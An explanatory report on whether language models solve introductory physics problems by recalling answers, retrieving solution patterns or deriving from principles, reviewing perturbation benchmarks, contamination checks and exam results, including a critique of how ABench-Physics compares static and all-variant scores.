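# Can large language models solve introductory physics problems when the numbers change and distractors are added?

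## What changing a physics problem can test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve many of the problems in an introductory physics course. To find out how, researchers change a problem in a controlled way and check whether the model still answers correctly. Such a change is usually called a perturbation, and each altered problem is a variant. Some perturbations only change a number. Others add an irrelevant fact, remove a relevant one, move the problem to a new setting, or replace the laws of physics.

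A language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns in an enormous body of training text to estimate which words are likely to come next. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023) explains this to physics teachers by comparing it to e-mail auto-complete. Companies then train the model further so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Reasoning models, which came onto the market in late 2024, are language models trained to write out lengthy working before they answer.

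### A block on a ramp

Take a problem that almost every first course contains. A block starts from rest at a height h = 5 m on a frictionless ramp. How fast is it moving at the bottom? The ramp pushes on the block at right angles to its motion and so does no work on it. Gravity does all the work, and the potential energy that the block loses, mgh, turns into kinetic energy, ½mv²:

mgh = ½mv², so v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 × 5) = 9.90 m/s

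The mass m cancels, and neither the steepness nor the shape of the ramp matters. OpenStax's *7.3 Gravitational Potential Energy*, a chapter of a free college textbook, has the same derivation for a roller coaster that drops 20 m and reaches 19.8 m/s. The two problems are isomorphic, meaning they need the same principles and solution structure and differ only in setting and values.

A model that answers 9.90 m/s may have worked out the answer, or the problem may have been in its training data. The tutoring site Vedantu gives a full solution for a block on a frictionless ramp with h = 5 m and g rounded to 10 m/s², on a page that shows more than 230,000 views. Problems of this kind also enter training data from books. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, used a language model to extract 59,094 physics questions with answers from 1,685 books they had collected from the web. They removed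 duplicates, defective items and overlaps with well-known tests, then released the remaining 41,443 pairs as open training data. OpenStax forbids anyone to train language models on its book without permission, but a problem this common can still enter training data from other sources.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations as well as word-for-word copies, along with teaching materials and solution write-ups that keep a problem's structure but change its surface details. In 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic left the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test of mechanics, out of their trials of ChatGPT because it had probably appeared many times in the training data.

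OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for questions from AP Physics 2, a college-level American exam for school pupils. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put contamination at 12%, and GPT-4's grade was 4 out of 5 with or without the affected questions. That percentage comes from a single question, since the check flagged one of the four free-response questions and none of the 45 multiple-choice ones. The check took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training text for them. If someone has changed the height of a ramp or turned a block into a crate, a string that spans the change no longer matches.

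*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check misses on programming problems, which was possible because the study used a model whose training data is public. The researchers collected pairs in which learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, however different the two look. GPT-4's 50-character check removed 6.5% of those pairs for one benchmark and 0.3% for the other. The study did not cover physics, but mechanics textbooks reuse problems at least as freely as programming courses do. OpenAI's result is therefore some evidence about copied questions but almost none about twins of the Vedantu kind.

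### Three sources of a correct answer

A model can reach 9.90 m/s in at least three ways. Answer recall is repeating an answer seen in training. Solution-pattern retrieval is recognizing the type of problem and putting the new values into a remembered method, such as taking the square root of 2gh for a frictionless descent. Derivation from principles is working out which laws apply and deducing the answer from them, as in the energy argument above.

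The clearest demonstration of answer recall comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a public test set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from 2024, completed the text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. A model can hardly deduce the answer to a problem without seeing the last 40% of it. On a newly released set of problems, the same model completed none of the texts word for word and answered 2% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 texts. Recall can therefore be extensive, but it varies a great deal by model and test.

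The best evidence for solution-pattern retrieval is less direct. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). For simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million. Instead, a document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others too, and the influential documents often showed the procedure as a formula or code.

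Ruis and colleagues conclude that this is "unlike retrieval". By "retrieval" they mean only the retrieval of stored answers, and they have good evidence against that. But applying a learned procedure to new numbers is solution-pattern retrieval, and the study cannot show whether the models could have solved the problems without the procedure. It also covers only very easy problems and a small sample of the training text.

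The line between retrieval and derivation is not sharp, in people or in models. A physicist who sees a frictionless ramp writes down √(2gh) from memory, and deriving it would waste her time. Unlike a student who has only learnt the formula, she knows why it holds and so notices when it doesn't. Testing whether a solver has this understanding requires a problem where the formula fails.

### What the sources predict for each change

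The table shows how a solver that relied on only one source would answer the original ramp problem and five variants.

| Change to the ramp problem | Answer recall | Solution-pattern retrieval | Derivation from principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.90 m/s | 9.90 m/s | 9.90 m/s |
| Height is 3.2 m | 9.90 m/s | 7.92 m/s | 7.92 m/s |
| Text states the block's mass | 9.90 m/s | 9.90 m/s, if the remembered method drops the mass | 9.90 m/s |
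| Text omits the height | 9.90 m/s | √(2gh), or a number from a height the solver fills in | √(2gh), with a remark that the height is missing |
| A solid sphere rolls without slipping | 9.90 m/s | 8.37 m/s from the method for rolling, 9.90 m/s from the method for sliding | 8.37 m/s |
| Force equals mass times velocity | 9.90 m/s | 9.90 m/s | g sin θ, with a remark that the angle θ is missing |

A correct answer to an unaltered textbook problem is weak evidence of reasoning because all three sources lead to one, as the top row shows.

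The mass is a distractor, the term for added information that does not affect the correct answer. Benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic have added distractors to school arithmetic problems, where they mislead a solver that habitually uses every number given. In the ramp problem the mass is only a mild distractor, since many published versions state it even though it cancels. Because a distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged, a model that has memorised 9.90 m/s still passes, provided the extra words do not disrupt its recall. The same is true when the wording or setting changes but the values stay the same.

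Without the height, the problem is under-specified, meaning that the solver must estimate or assume missing data. An unqualified answer of 9.90 m/s would be a strong sign of recall, for the same reason that Qwen's answers to truncated problems were. Other replies are harder to interpret. A solver can recall √(2gh) as easily as derive it. A chatbot that assumes a height of 5 m may do so because its developers rewarded giving the user some answer, so whether it states the assumption matters more than the assumption itself.

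The rolling sphere needs a new term in the energy equation. Part of the energy now goes into rotation, ½Iω², where I = (2/5)mR² is the moment of inertia of a solid sphere and ω = v/R its rate of turning:

mgh = ½mv² + ½ × (2/5)mR² × (v/R)² = (7/10)mv², so v = √(10gh/7) = 8.37 m/s

A reply of 9.90 m/s shows that the solver applied the sliding-block method without checking whether it fitted. A reply of 8.37 m/s is only limited evidence of reasoning, because √(10gh/7) is also a stock answer that the solver could have memorized. The exam-preparation company BYJU'S lists it as the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the University of Guelph's *Biophysics Problem 46* works through a solid sphere on a 20 m hill.

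A wrong answer can reveal more than a right one about how a model reached it. USC Dornsife's handout *The Rolling Object Derby* (2023) gives the factor in a hollow sphere's moment of inertia as 3/5, but the standard value for a thin shell is 2/3. On the 5 m ramp, the standard value gives 7.67 m/s and the handout's gives 7.83 m/s. A model that answered 7.83 m/s for a thin shell probably did not derive the factor.

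The last change is to the law of motion. If force equals mass times velocity, the part of the weight that acts along the ramp, mg sin θ, sets the speed directly, so v = g sin θ, with g now in units of speed. The block reaches this speed at once and keeps it all the way down. The height, which determined the final speed under the original law, is now a distractor. The angle of the ramp didn't matter before, but now it is needed and the problem doesn't give it. The original formula, √(2gh), therefore gives no valid answer, however carefully it is applied.

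### Why new numbers are not enough

Changing the height from 5 m to 3.2 m is the easiest of these tests to run, since a program can do it thousands of times. Researchers replace the values in a problem with blanks to make a template, then fill the blanks at random. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 physics problems in *ABench-Physics*, and the benchmark SymPyBench also generates its variants from templates. The method is a sound way to detect answer recall. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) predicts that a model working from memory may keep giving the original answer after the edit. If a model still gave the original 9.90 m/s for a 3.2 m ramp, that would be hard to explain in any other way.

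The trouble starts when the model gets 7.92 m/s. One can write the effect of that answer on the odds between the two remaining explanations as a ratio:

P(7.92 | derivation) / P(7.92 | solution-pattern retrieval)

Both probabilities are close to 1, because each route ends in the same multiplication and square root. Their ratio is therefore also close to 1, so the answer barely shifts the odds, and testing ten thousand more heights would not change that.

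*GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, changed the numbers in 159 problems and found that scores barely moved and that models almost never gave the old answers. This is strong evidence against answer recall. The paper also takes it as strong evidence of "genuine reasoning", but a model that had learnt the standard methods of school geometry without understanding any of them would have produced the same result.

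A lower score also doesn't prove that the model relied on recall. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues that new numbers alter a problem's mathematical constraints, so a variant may be harder than the original. The ramp problem shows this on a small scale. With g = 10 m/s², the original requires the square root of 100, while the version with 3.2 m and g = 9.8 m/s² requires the square root of 62.72. A model that makes an arithmetic error on the second may still understand the physics of both.

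To tell whether a model is deriving a solution or retrieving a familiar pattern, a test has to change the problem so that the original method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 279 hard competition problems in mathematics. It used two variants of each, one that the original method still solves and one, with almost the same wording, that it does not. GPT-4-turbo scored 57.0% on the originals, 55.2% on the first kind of variant and 34.4% on the second. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 94.3%, 95.0% and 78.5%, so changing only the numbers would have revealed almost no weakness in either model.

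The drop could, however, come from misapplied memory or from greater difficulty, since Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the variants that break the method are also harder. Their analysis of individual mistakes is therefore more informative than the totals. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, picked at random from a round table of ten, sat side by side; the answer is 1/12. In the variant, the three speak in a set order and the second speaker must have sat next to both of the others, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of misapplied memory. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but the mistake is the same as answering 9.90 m/s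 for a rolling sphere.

A test can go further than changing the problem and change the physical law. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) writes a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of rules under which the task takes place. A new height changes x, and a new law of motion changes w. If the two versions are equally hard, a solver with a general procedure should do about equally well under the old and new rules, while a solver whose procedure fits only the usual rules should do worse under the new ones. The paper's examples include addition in base 9. In physics, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used an invented world with the law F = mv.

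A model can also fail such a test because it did not understand the new rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues check for this by asking a much easier question about the same rule. For the ramp, the question could be what a force of 6 units does to a block with a mass of 2 units. The block has a velocity of 3 under the new law and an acceleration of 3 under Newton's. A correct answer might also come from memory, since they do not guarantee that a changed rule is absent from the training data. Many textbooks cover base 9, and teachers have written for decades about physics students' misconception that force is proportional to velocity. Still, pages that work out a ramp problem under that law must be far rarer than pages that arrive at √(2gh).

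## How well models solve unchanged textbook and exam problems

A drop in score on altered problems means little without the score on the originals, which has risen a great deal since 2023. In January of that year, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, would have narrowly passed a first-year physics course. A small reasoning model from 2025 solved 96% of the text-only exercises in a standard textbook.

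### ChatGPT takes a course

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT the work from a calculus-based course he had taught at Michigan State University. It solved 55% of 76 homework problems, with up to five attempts at most of them and hints from Kortemeyer between attempts. On the final exam in mechanics, where only the first answer counted, it got 14 of 30 questions right (47%). Better marks for programming exercises and in-class quiz questions raised its total to just under 55%, a grade of 1.5 out of 4.0. That grade earns credit for the course, but students need an average of 2.0 to graduate.

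On the exam, five of the wrong answers were wrong only because of arithmetic, and five of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning. In the homework, ChatGPT made calculation errors in 25 of 51 numerical problems. Kortemeyer estimated that with reliable arithmetic it would have scored 60% overall and earned a grade of 2.0.

The course's online system randomizes the numbers, answer options or graphs in each student's problems, so recalled answers can explain little of the 55%. Much of it can still come from recalled solution patterns, since, as Kortemeyer notes, solutions to virtually every homework problem ever assigned are online.

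Kortemeyer's study included one unplanned comparison between versions of a problem, because a thermodynamics problem from the homework reappeared on the exam with new numbers. ChatGPT had failed the homework version despite several attempts and help, but it solved the exam version on the first try. Kortemeyer attributes the difference to chance, because the program picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. If ChatGPT had instead solved the homework version and failed the exam version, the new numbers would have seemed to be the cause. A single run on each version is therefore weak evidence of whether changing the numbers affects performance.

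### The Force Concept Inventory

Course grades depend on arithmetic as well as physics, but the Force Concept Inventory, which physics teachers have used since 1992, requires minimal calculation. Its 30 multiple-choice questions about motion and forces, each with five options and one correct answer, are meant to distinguish students who understand Newton's laws from those who have only learnt procedures. Its designers treat 60% as the point where a student has just begun to use Newtonian ideas coherently. In Kortemeyer's test, ChatGPT answered 18 of the 30 questions correctly, or exactly 60%.

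A few weeks later, West (2023) reported in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* that GPT-3.5 answered 15 questions correctly and the newly released GPT-4 answered 28. Among students at the end of an introductory course at a large American university, GPT-3.5's score would fall in the 39th percentile and GPT-4's above the 96th. West also rated 26 of GPT-4's 30 explanations as entirely correct at expert level.

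One question shows the difference between the two models. A ball on a rope moves in a circle, and the rope breaks while the ball is heading north. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball would continue along the tangent to the circle, but then placed that tangent to the east and finally chose a path curving west. GPT-4 answered that the ball would keep going north in a straight line. West guesses that the training text often links such problems to the word "tangential" but not to "north", which a model has to get from the problem itself.

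Polverini and Gregorcic left the test out of their trials because they thought GPT-4 could have seen it already. West thought this unlikely, because Common Crawl, a public archive of web text that supplied much of the training data, had not indexed the few websites most likely to hold the solutions. But OpenAI keeps the full contents of the training data secret, so the solutions could have come from another source. West also had to edit 26 of the 30 questions, mostly to replace figures with descriptions, and GPT-4's answers barely changed when he altered irrelevant details in some of them, such as when a boy with a steel ball became a girl with a rock. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but GPT-4 could still have remembered the gist of each question.

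A more casual question caused trouble. West described racing toy vehicles off a dining table with his son, and asked whether the big truck he was pushing flew further than the boy's little car because it was bulkier. An object that leaves a table of height H horizontally at speed v lands at a distance

d = v√(2H/g)

if air resistance is negligible. Mass does not appear, so the likely explanation is that the father pushed harder and the truck left the table faster. GPT-4 replied that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which carried it further. West concedes that this is harder than the inventory's question on the same physics, because the solver must work backwards to a difference in speed. He tried only three questions of this kind, and others got better answers with different wording. Still, the error is a basic one for a model that had just scored 28 out of 30.

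### Against Olympiad contestants

By 2024 the leading models could handle much harder problems. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The earlier results they summarize are modest. On Yeadon's set of 1,337 questions, GPT-3.5 did worse as the exams became more advanced. In a Stanford study of 40 problems, GPT-4 solved 62.5% of those that were fully specified.

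Each model solved every problem 20 times, and graders applied the competition's own marking schemes, which give credit for intermediate steps. Both models beat the contestants on average. GPT-4o led by 0.87 to 1.25 standard deviations, depending on the instructions given with the problem, and o1-preview, a reasoning model, led by 2.28. These figures somewhat overstate the models' advantage, because the "exams" are random combinations of solutions to separate problems, and some contestants reached their problem late in a timed paper and may have run out of time. GPT-4o was clearly ahead on only three of the six individual problems, while o1-preview was ahead on five.

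Four of the problems were online with their solutions before October 2023, when the models' training data ends. The other two were not, so they offer a small test of whether the models relied on recall. In one, about pulling a sled against friction, nearly all the models' solutions earned close to full marks and clearly beat the contestants'. In the other, about a double Doppler shift, o1-preview had no significant lead. The sled result shows that a model could do well without having seen the problem, although the method was surely familiar because sled friction is such a common exercise.

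The written solutions give better evidence of retrieval than the scores do. In three of the problems, both models stated advanced formulas without deriving them. Some of o1-preview's Doppler solutions reached the right result this way and lost most of the marks, yet the model produced a correct derivation when the researchers asked for one. GPT-4o made a less excusable mistake on a problem about a helicopter for Mars. Most of its solutions correctly calculated the planet's gravity, as the problem asked, but then ignored the result, sometimes by assuming that the helicopter weighs the same on Mars as on Earth.

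Tschisgale and colleagues also repeated their test six weeks later with the same problems and instructions. On some problems GPT-4o's scores had changed significantly, probably because OpenAI had altered the model without announcing it. Researchers who test the original problems in one month and the variants in another can therefore measure a drop that the variants didn't cause.

### A textbook, problem by problem

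The most thorough results for ordinary exercises come from problems in *Fundamentals of Physics*, the textbook by Halliday, Resnick and Walker. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (Bralin and Rebello, 2025) tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, on 408 text-only problems from the first volume. The model attempted each problem five times and got all five answers right on 94% of the problems.

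The model solved every problem in the chapters on straight-line motion, vectors, and kinetic energy and work. It did worst on the second chapter on waves, where it solved 22 of 29 problems. Bralin and Rebello suggest that the later topics need more detailed calculation, or that the internet has less text about them than about mechanics. The second explanation would suggest that the model depends on its training data, but the study provides no way to separate the two.

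One of the 24 failures is a good example of a familiar step that happens not to fit. A particle moves counterclockwise in a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is (6, 4) m/s² at 2 s and (4, −6) m/s² at 5 s, less than one full turn later, and the question asks for the radius. The two vectors are at right angles, which suggests a quarter turn. But a counterclockwise quarter turn would take (6, 4) to (−4, 6), so the particle must have made three quarters of a turn in those 3 s:

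ω = (3π/2)/3 = 1.57 rad/s, so r = a/ω² = 7.21/2.47 = 2.92 m

The model considered only the quarter turn, which gives a radius of 26.3 m. Other failures were calculation errors, and at least one was partly due to the original problem, which did not make clear whether a pressure included atmospheric pressure.

The follow-up, *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026), covers both volumes and includes problems with figures. The researchers ran o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, five times on each of 1,203 problems, and this time they averaged the scores over the runs. GPT-5 marked the answers, and the researchers found 14 errors in the 600 marks they checked. The model scored about 90% overall, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with text and an image. The 96% is not evidence that o4-mini was better than o3-mini at text, because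 an average over runs is always at least as high as the share of problems with five correct runs.

Images seem to cause most of the difficulty. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, which covers the simplest physics in the book, o4-mini was right every time on the 25 text-only problems but only 46% of the time on the ten with images. In the first chapter on waves, it scored 93% on text-only problems and 17% on image problems, though there were only seven of the latter. Scores differed little between broad subject areas, ranging from 87% in optics and electromagnetic waves to 93% in thermodynamics.

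Accuracy also fell with difficulty, from 94% on problems the textbook labels easy to 88% on medium and 84% on hard ones. The odds of a correct answer were about half as high for a medium problem as for an easy one. In their conclusion, Bralin and Rebello mistakenly describe this as a fall of 0.51 in probability, but the probability fell by only about 0.06. They did not analyze difficulty separately for problems with and without images, so images could account for part of the decline.

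o4-mini wrote almost twice as much on medium and hard problems as on easy ones. A model that only repeated stored answers would not need to write more for harder problems, so this is mild evidence against answer recall. It is still consistent with retrieving solution patterns, because harder problems also have longer standard solutions. The choice of problems also favors memory, because both studies used only odd-numbered problems, whose answers are printed in the book. In their 2025 paper, Bralin and Rebello note that high accuracy is expected if the training data contains enough problems of this sort.

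### Ten years of AP exams

Exams test more than whether the final number is right. For *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on the free-response questions from the 2015 to 2025 AP Physics 1 and 2 exams, excluding 2020. AP Physics 1 is mostly mechanics, and AP Physics 2 covers topics such as electricity, heat and optics. The researchers ran the tests between October and December 2025, and three physics teachers marked the answers using the official guidelines.

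| System | AP Physics 1: mean (range across years) | AP Physics 2: mean (range across years) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 mini | 86.6% (73.0–97.8%) | 82.5% (70.0–97.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% (72.6–100%) | 91.2% (83.2–99.3%) |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 91.7% (71.9–100%) | 84.1% (73.1–92.9%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.7% (72.0–100%) | 92.0% (84.1–97.8%) |

The ranges matter more here than the means. Claude scored 71.9% on the 2017 AP Physics 1 exam and 100% on the 2021 exam, a difference of 28 percentage points between two sets of unaltered questions. Variants have to be compared with their own originals, because comparing variants of one year's questions with another year's originals could show a large drop even if the changes had no effect.

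The 2017 exam was among the hardest for all four systems, which scored between 71.9% and 76.4% on it, although its questions and marking guidelines had been public for years. If the systems had earned most of their marks by remembering answers, an exam this old should not have been so hard for them.

Many of the lost marks involved diagrams, graphs and directions. In one question from 2017, which resembles the block on a ramp, two blocks slide down frictionless ramps of equal height but different shape, leave the table and fall to the floor. Several responses concluded that the blocks land at the same time because they leave the table at the same height. The falls take equally long, but the time on each ramp depends on its shape. Paul and colleagues class this as a misreading of the diagram. The models could just as well have applied a remembered rule about falling objects to a question that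 needs more than that rule.

### Newer models and newly written problems

These studies lag well behind model releases, and the textbook results of July 2026 are for a model released 15 months earlier. Scores on much harder physics give some idea of how well the models of late 2026 would do on textbook problems. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page lists results on about 70 research-level problems, and the best is 35.7%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model that can solve a third of such problems is unlikely to have much difficulty with text-only exercises from a first course, but this is inferred from the harder problems rather than measured.

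Even a score near 100% on a famous textbook would not show whether a model worked out the answers or had seen them in training. One remedy is to write new problems. For *PHYBench*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 178 physics students at Peking University to help write, adapt and refine problems from high-school to Olympiad level, and kept 500. All are text-only, and each answer is a formula. In spring 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 36.9% right. Physics students from the same university, many of them at gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, averaged 61.9%.

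In one of the problems, three balls of mass m hang in a vertical line on three strings of length l. A hammer gives the top ball a horizontal speed v₀, and the solver must find the tension in the middle string at that instant. The top ball starts to move in a circle around the ceiling hook, so it accelerates upward at v₀²/l. Seen from the top ball, the second ball also moves in a circle at speed v₀, which adds another v₀²/l. The third ball is at rest relative to the second and shares its acceleration, 2v₀²/l. The middle string has to support and accelerate the two lower balls:

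T − 2mg = 2m × 2v₀²/l, so T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l

DeepSeek R1 answered 2mg + 2mv₀²/l, which counts only one of the two accelerations. Someone who knows the formula for a single pendulum can easily make this mistake, because a pendulum hangs from a fixed point, while here the upper end of the string is accelerating.

At its default setting, o4-mini scored 24.9% on PHYBench, compared with the 96% that Bralin and Rebello measured on text-only textbook exercises. The new problems are much harder, as the students' average shows, and a formula with one wrong coefficient counts as a failure, so the 71-point gap can't be attributed to memory alone. DeepSeek R1 wrote about twice as much per problem on PHYBench as on OlympiadBench, a collection of published competition problems, which also suggests that difficulty explains a good part of the gap.

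The PHYBench problems are also new only in a limited sense. Qiu and colleagues adapted them from existing exercises, some of them public, and made sure only that a direct web search would not easily find them. A stored answer is therefore unlikely to help, but the standard methods of mechanics still work. The scores are also out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far behind the models of late 2026, and one that solves a third of CritPt's research problems would very probably do much better on PHYBench. A high score would be good evidence that the model is not repeating stored answers. However, researchers would need to compare unfamiliar problems with familiar ones of the same difficulty to measure how much unfamiliarity lowers a model's score.

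## Tests that change the numbers

Two physics benchmarks test how well models handle changed numbers. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 15 models scored an average of 22.5 percentage points lower on one of them, ABench-Physics, when the numbers changed. They took this as a sign of pattern matching, but the drop comes from comparing two different kinds of score, so a model could show it even if the new numbers were no harder for it.

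### How a problem becomes a template

The other benchmark documents its construction in more detail. Imani, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SymPyBench*, started from openly licensed university exercises and made 15,045 problem instances out of them. In one exercise, a winch motor draws a current I at a voltage V and lifts a weight F through a distance d in a time t, at constant speed. The solver has to find the electrical power the motor uses, the power that goes into lifting, and the motor's resistance R, assuming that the remaining power heats the motor. Power lost as heat is I²R, so

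P_motor = IV, P_lift = Fd/t, R = (IV − Fd/t)/I²

Software extracts the text of each exercise and discards those that depend on a figure or an earlier question. A language model from Meta's Llama family then sorts the text into the question, the reasoning steps, the inputs with their units, the outputs and any physical constants. It replaces each input with a blank, so that the current becomes {I}, and writes three wordings of the template. It also writes a short Python program that computes the answers. The researchers run this program on the exercise's original values and keep it only if the output matches the known answer, which happened for about 88% of problems. The software can then draw new values, typically 20 to 50% above or below the originals, and the program computes the new answers.

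Two of the published sets of inputs for the winch give these results:

| Quantity | One set | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 23.7 A | 13.7 A |
| Voltage | 128 V | 105 V |
| Weight | 4,200 N | 4,660 N |
| Distance | 6.44 m | 6.23 m |
| Time | 30.7 s | 22.3 s |
| Power used by the motor | 3,034 W | 1,439 W |
| Power used for lifting | 881 W | 1,302 W |
| Resistance | 3.83 Ω | 0.73 Ω |

The physics is the same for both sets, but the second needs more careful arithmetic. With 23.7 A, most of the power turns into heat, and rounding the lifting power from 881 W to 880 W changes the resistance by only 0.05%. With 13.7 A, the heat is 137 W, a small difference between two large numbers. Rounding 1,302 W to 1,300 W raises the resistance by 1.4%, enough to fail a test that accepts errors of up to 1%. The answers printed with the example are off by about this much. They give 0.72 Ω for the second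 set and 0.31 Ω for a third, where the formula gives 0.728 Ω and 0.304 Ω. If the benchmark's reference answers had similar errors, a strict grader would reject correct work.

Random values can also make a problem physically impossible. Suppose the software picks a current of 13.7 A, a voltage of 105 V, a weight of 4,760 N, a distance of 10.2 m and a time of 19.2 s, all of which appear somewhere in the published sets for the winch. The motor would then take in 1,439 W and deliver 2,529 W, and the program would return a resistance of −5.8 Ω. Checking the program on the original values can't catch this, because the code is correct and the problem lies in the new combination of values.

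Imani and colleagues had people review all the problems, but their published examples include at least one impossible problem. In it, the solver must find the electric field at an electron's most probable distance, 3.33 × 10⁻¹¹ m, from a nucleus with 1.3 protons. The original was presumably a hydrogen atom, with one proton and a distance of 5.29 × 10⁻¹¹ m, since both changes would then be within the 20–50% range. Coulomb's law gives 1.69 × 10¹² N/C for the new numbers. A model earns the mark for that answer and may lose it for pointing out that protons come in whole numbers. The distance is also wrong for the charge, because a single electron's most probable distance is inversely proportional to the nuclear charge. With 1.3 protons, it would be 4.07 × 10⁻¹¹ m.

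A newer method attaches a condition to every formula. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TIRE*, store each formula with a description of when it applies, and instruct a language model to choose values that are physically admissible. Take a block released from rest on a rough ramp with a friction coefficient μ of 0.4. Its acceleration is

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

but only if tan θ is greater than μ, since otherwise the block stays where it is. At 30° the formula gives 1.5 m/s². A random shift to 18° would give −0.7 m/s², a block that slides uphill by itself, and the stored condition is there to exclude that angle. The safeguard still depends on the judgment of a language model, since the program checks only the computation. For generated quiz questions, the rubric in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) likewise asks whether all values have reasonable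 magnitudes and units.

### ABench-Physics and its two scores

ABench-Physics has 100 templates, drawn from textbooks and exam papers, and the released version has three variations of each. An answer counts as correct if it lies within 1% of the reference value. This tolerance is strict enough that a solver who rounds g from 9.8 to 10 m/s² on the frictionless ramp fails at every height, because the calculated speed is 1.02% too high.

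The static score is the percentage of the 100 problems that a model solves in their fixed form. The dynamic score is an all-variants score, so a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every variation. The table's last column is the static score, written as a fraction and cubed. This column is not in Zhang and colleagues' paper and is explained below.

| Model | Static score | Dynamic score | Cube of static score |
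|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% | 51% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 77% | 55% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 75% | 53% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 48% | 42% |
| o1 | 75% | 55% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 75% | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73% | 54% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 73% | 52% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 71% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70% | 50% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 51% | 34% |
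| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 59% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen-Max | 54% | 28% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen-32B | 49% | 22% | 12% |

Every model's dynamic score is 19 to 28 points lower than its static score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drop shows that models often rely on "superficial pattern matching" instead of stable algebra, because the structure of each problem stays the same. But the dynamic score requires several correct answers per problem, while the static score requires one, so the dynamic score would be lower even if changing the numbers made no difference.

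### What three correct answers in a row imply

Suppose a model's chance of solving a particular problem is q, whatever the numbers are. Its static score p is then the average of q over all the problems. If its errors on the three variations are independent, it solves all three with probability q³, so its expected dynamic score is the average of q³ over all the problems.

How far the dynamic score falls below p depends on how the errors are distributed across problems. If the model either always or never solves each problem, q is 1 or 0, q³ equals q, and the dynamic score is also p. If the model is equally likely to solve every problem, the dynamic score is p³. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, p is 0.75 and p³ is 0.42. A dynamic score anywhere from 42% to 75% could therefore occur even if changing the numbers had no effect, and the reported 53% is within that range.

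All 15 models have dynamic scores between p³ and p, where p is the model's accuracy on single variations. If all of them had scored p³, the mean drop would have been 34.5 points, 12 more than the drop measured on the benchmark, even with no loss of accuracy on single variations. A realistic model falls between these limits. For example, a model that always solves 44 of 100 problems and has a 55% chance on each variation of the other 56 would average 75% on single variations and solve all three variations of 53% of the problems, matching Gemini's two scores.

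A dynamic score of 53% could come from an accuracy per variant as low as 53% or, if errors are again assumed to be independent, as high as 81%, the cube root of 0.53. New numbers might therefore have lowered Gemini's accuracy by as much as 22 points, left it unchanged, or raised it slightly. The table doesn't rule out a real effect, but Zhang and colleagues would need to publish the accuracy per variant to show one.

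Their paper also doesn't state whether the original version counts as one of the variants. If it does, the dynamic score can't be higher than the static one, because a model has to solve the original to get credit for the set. If the original is added to the three variations, making four versions, the lower limit for Gemini falls from 42% to p⁴, or 32%.

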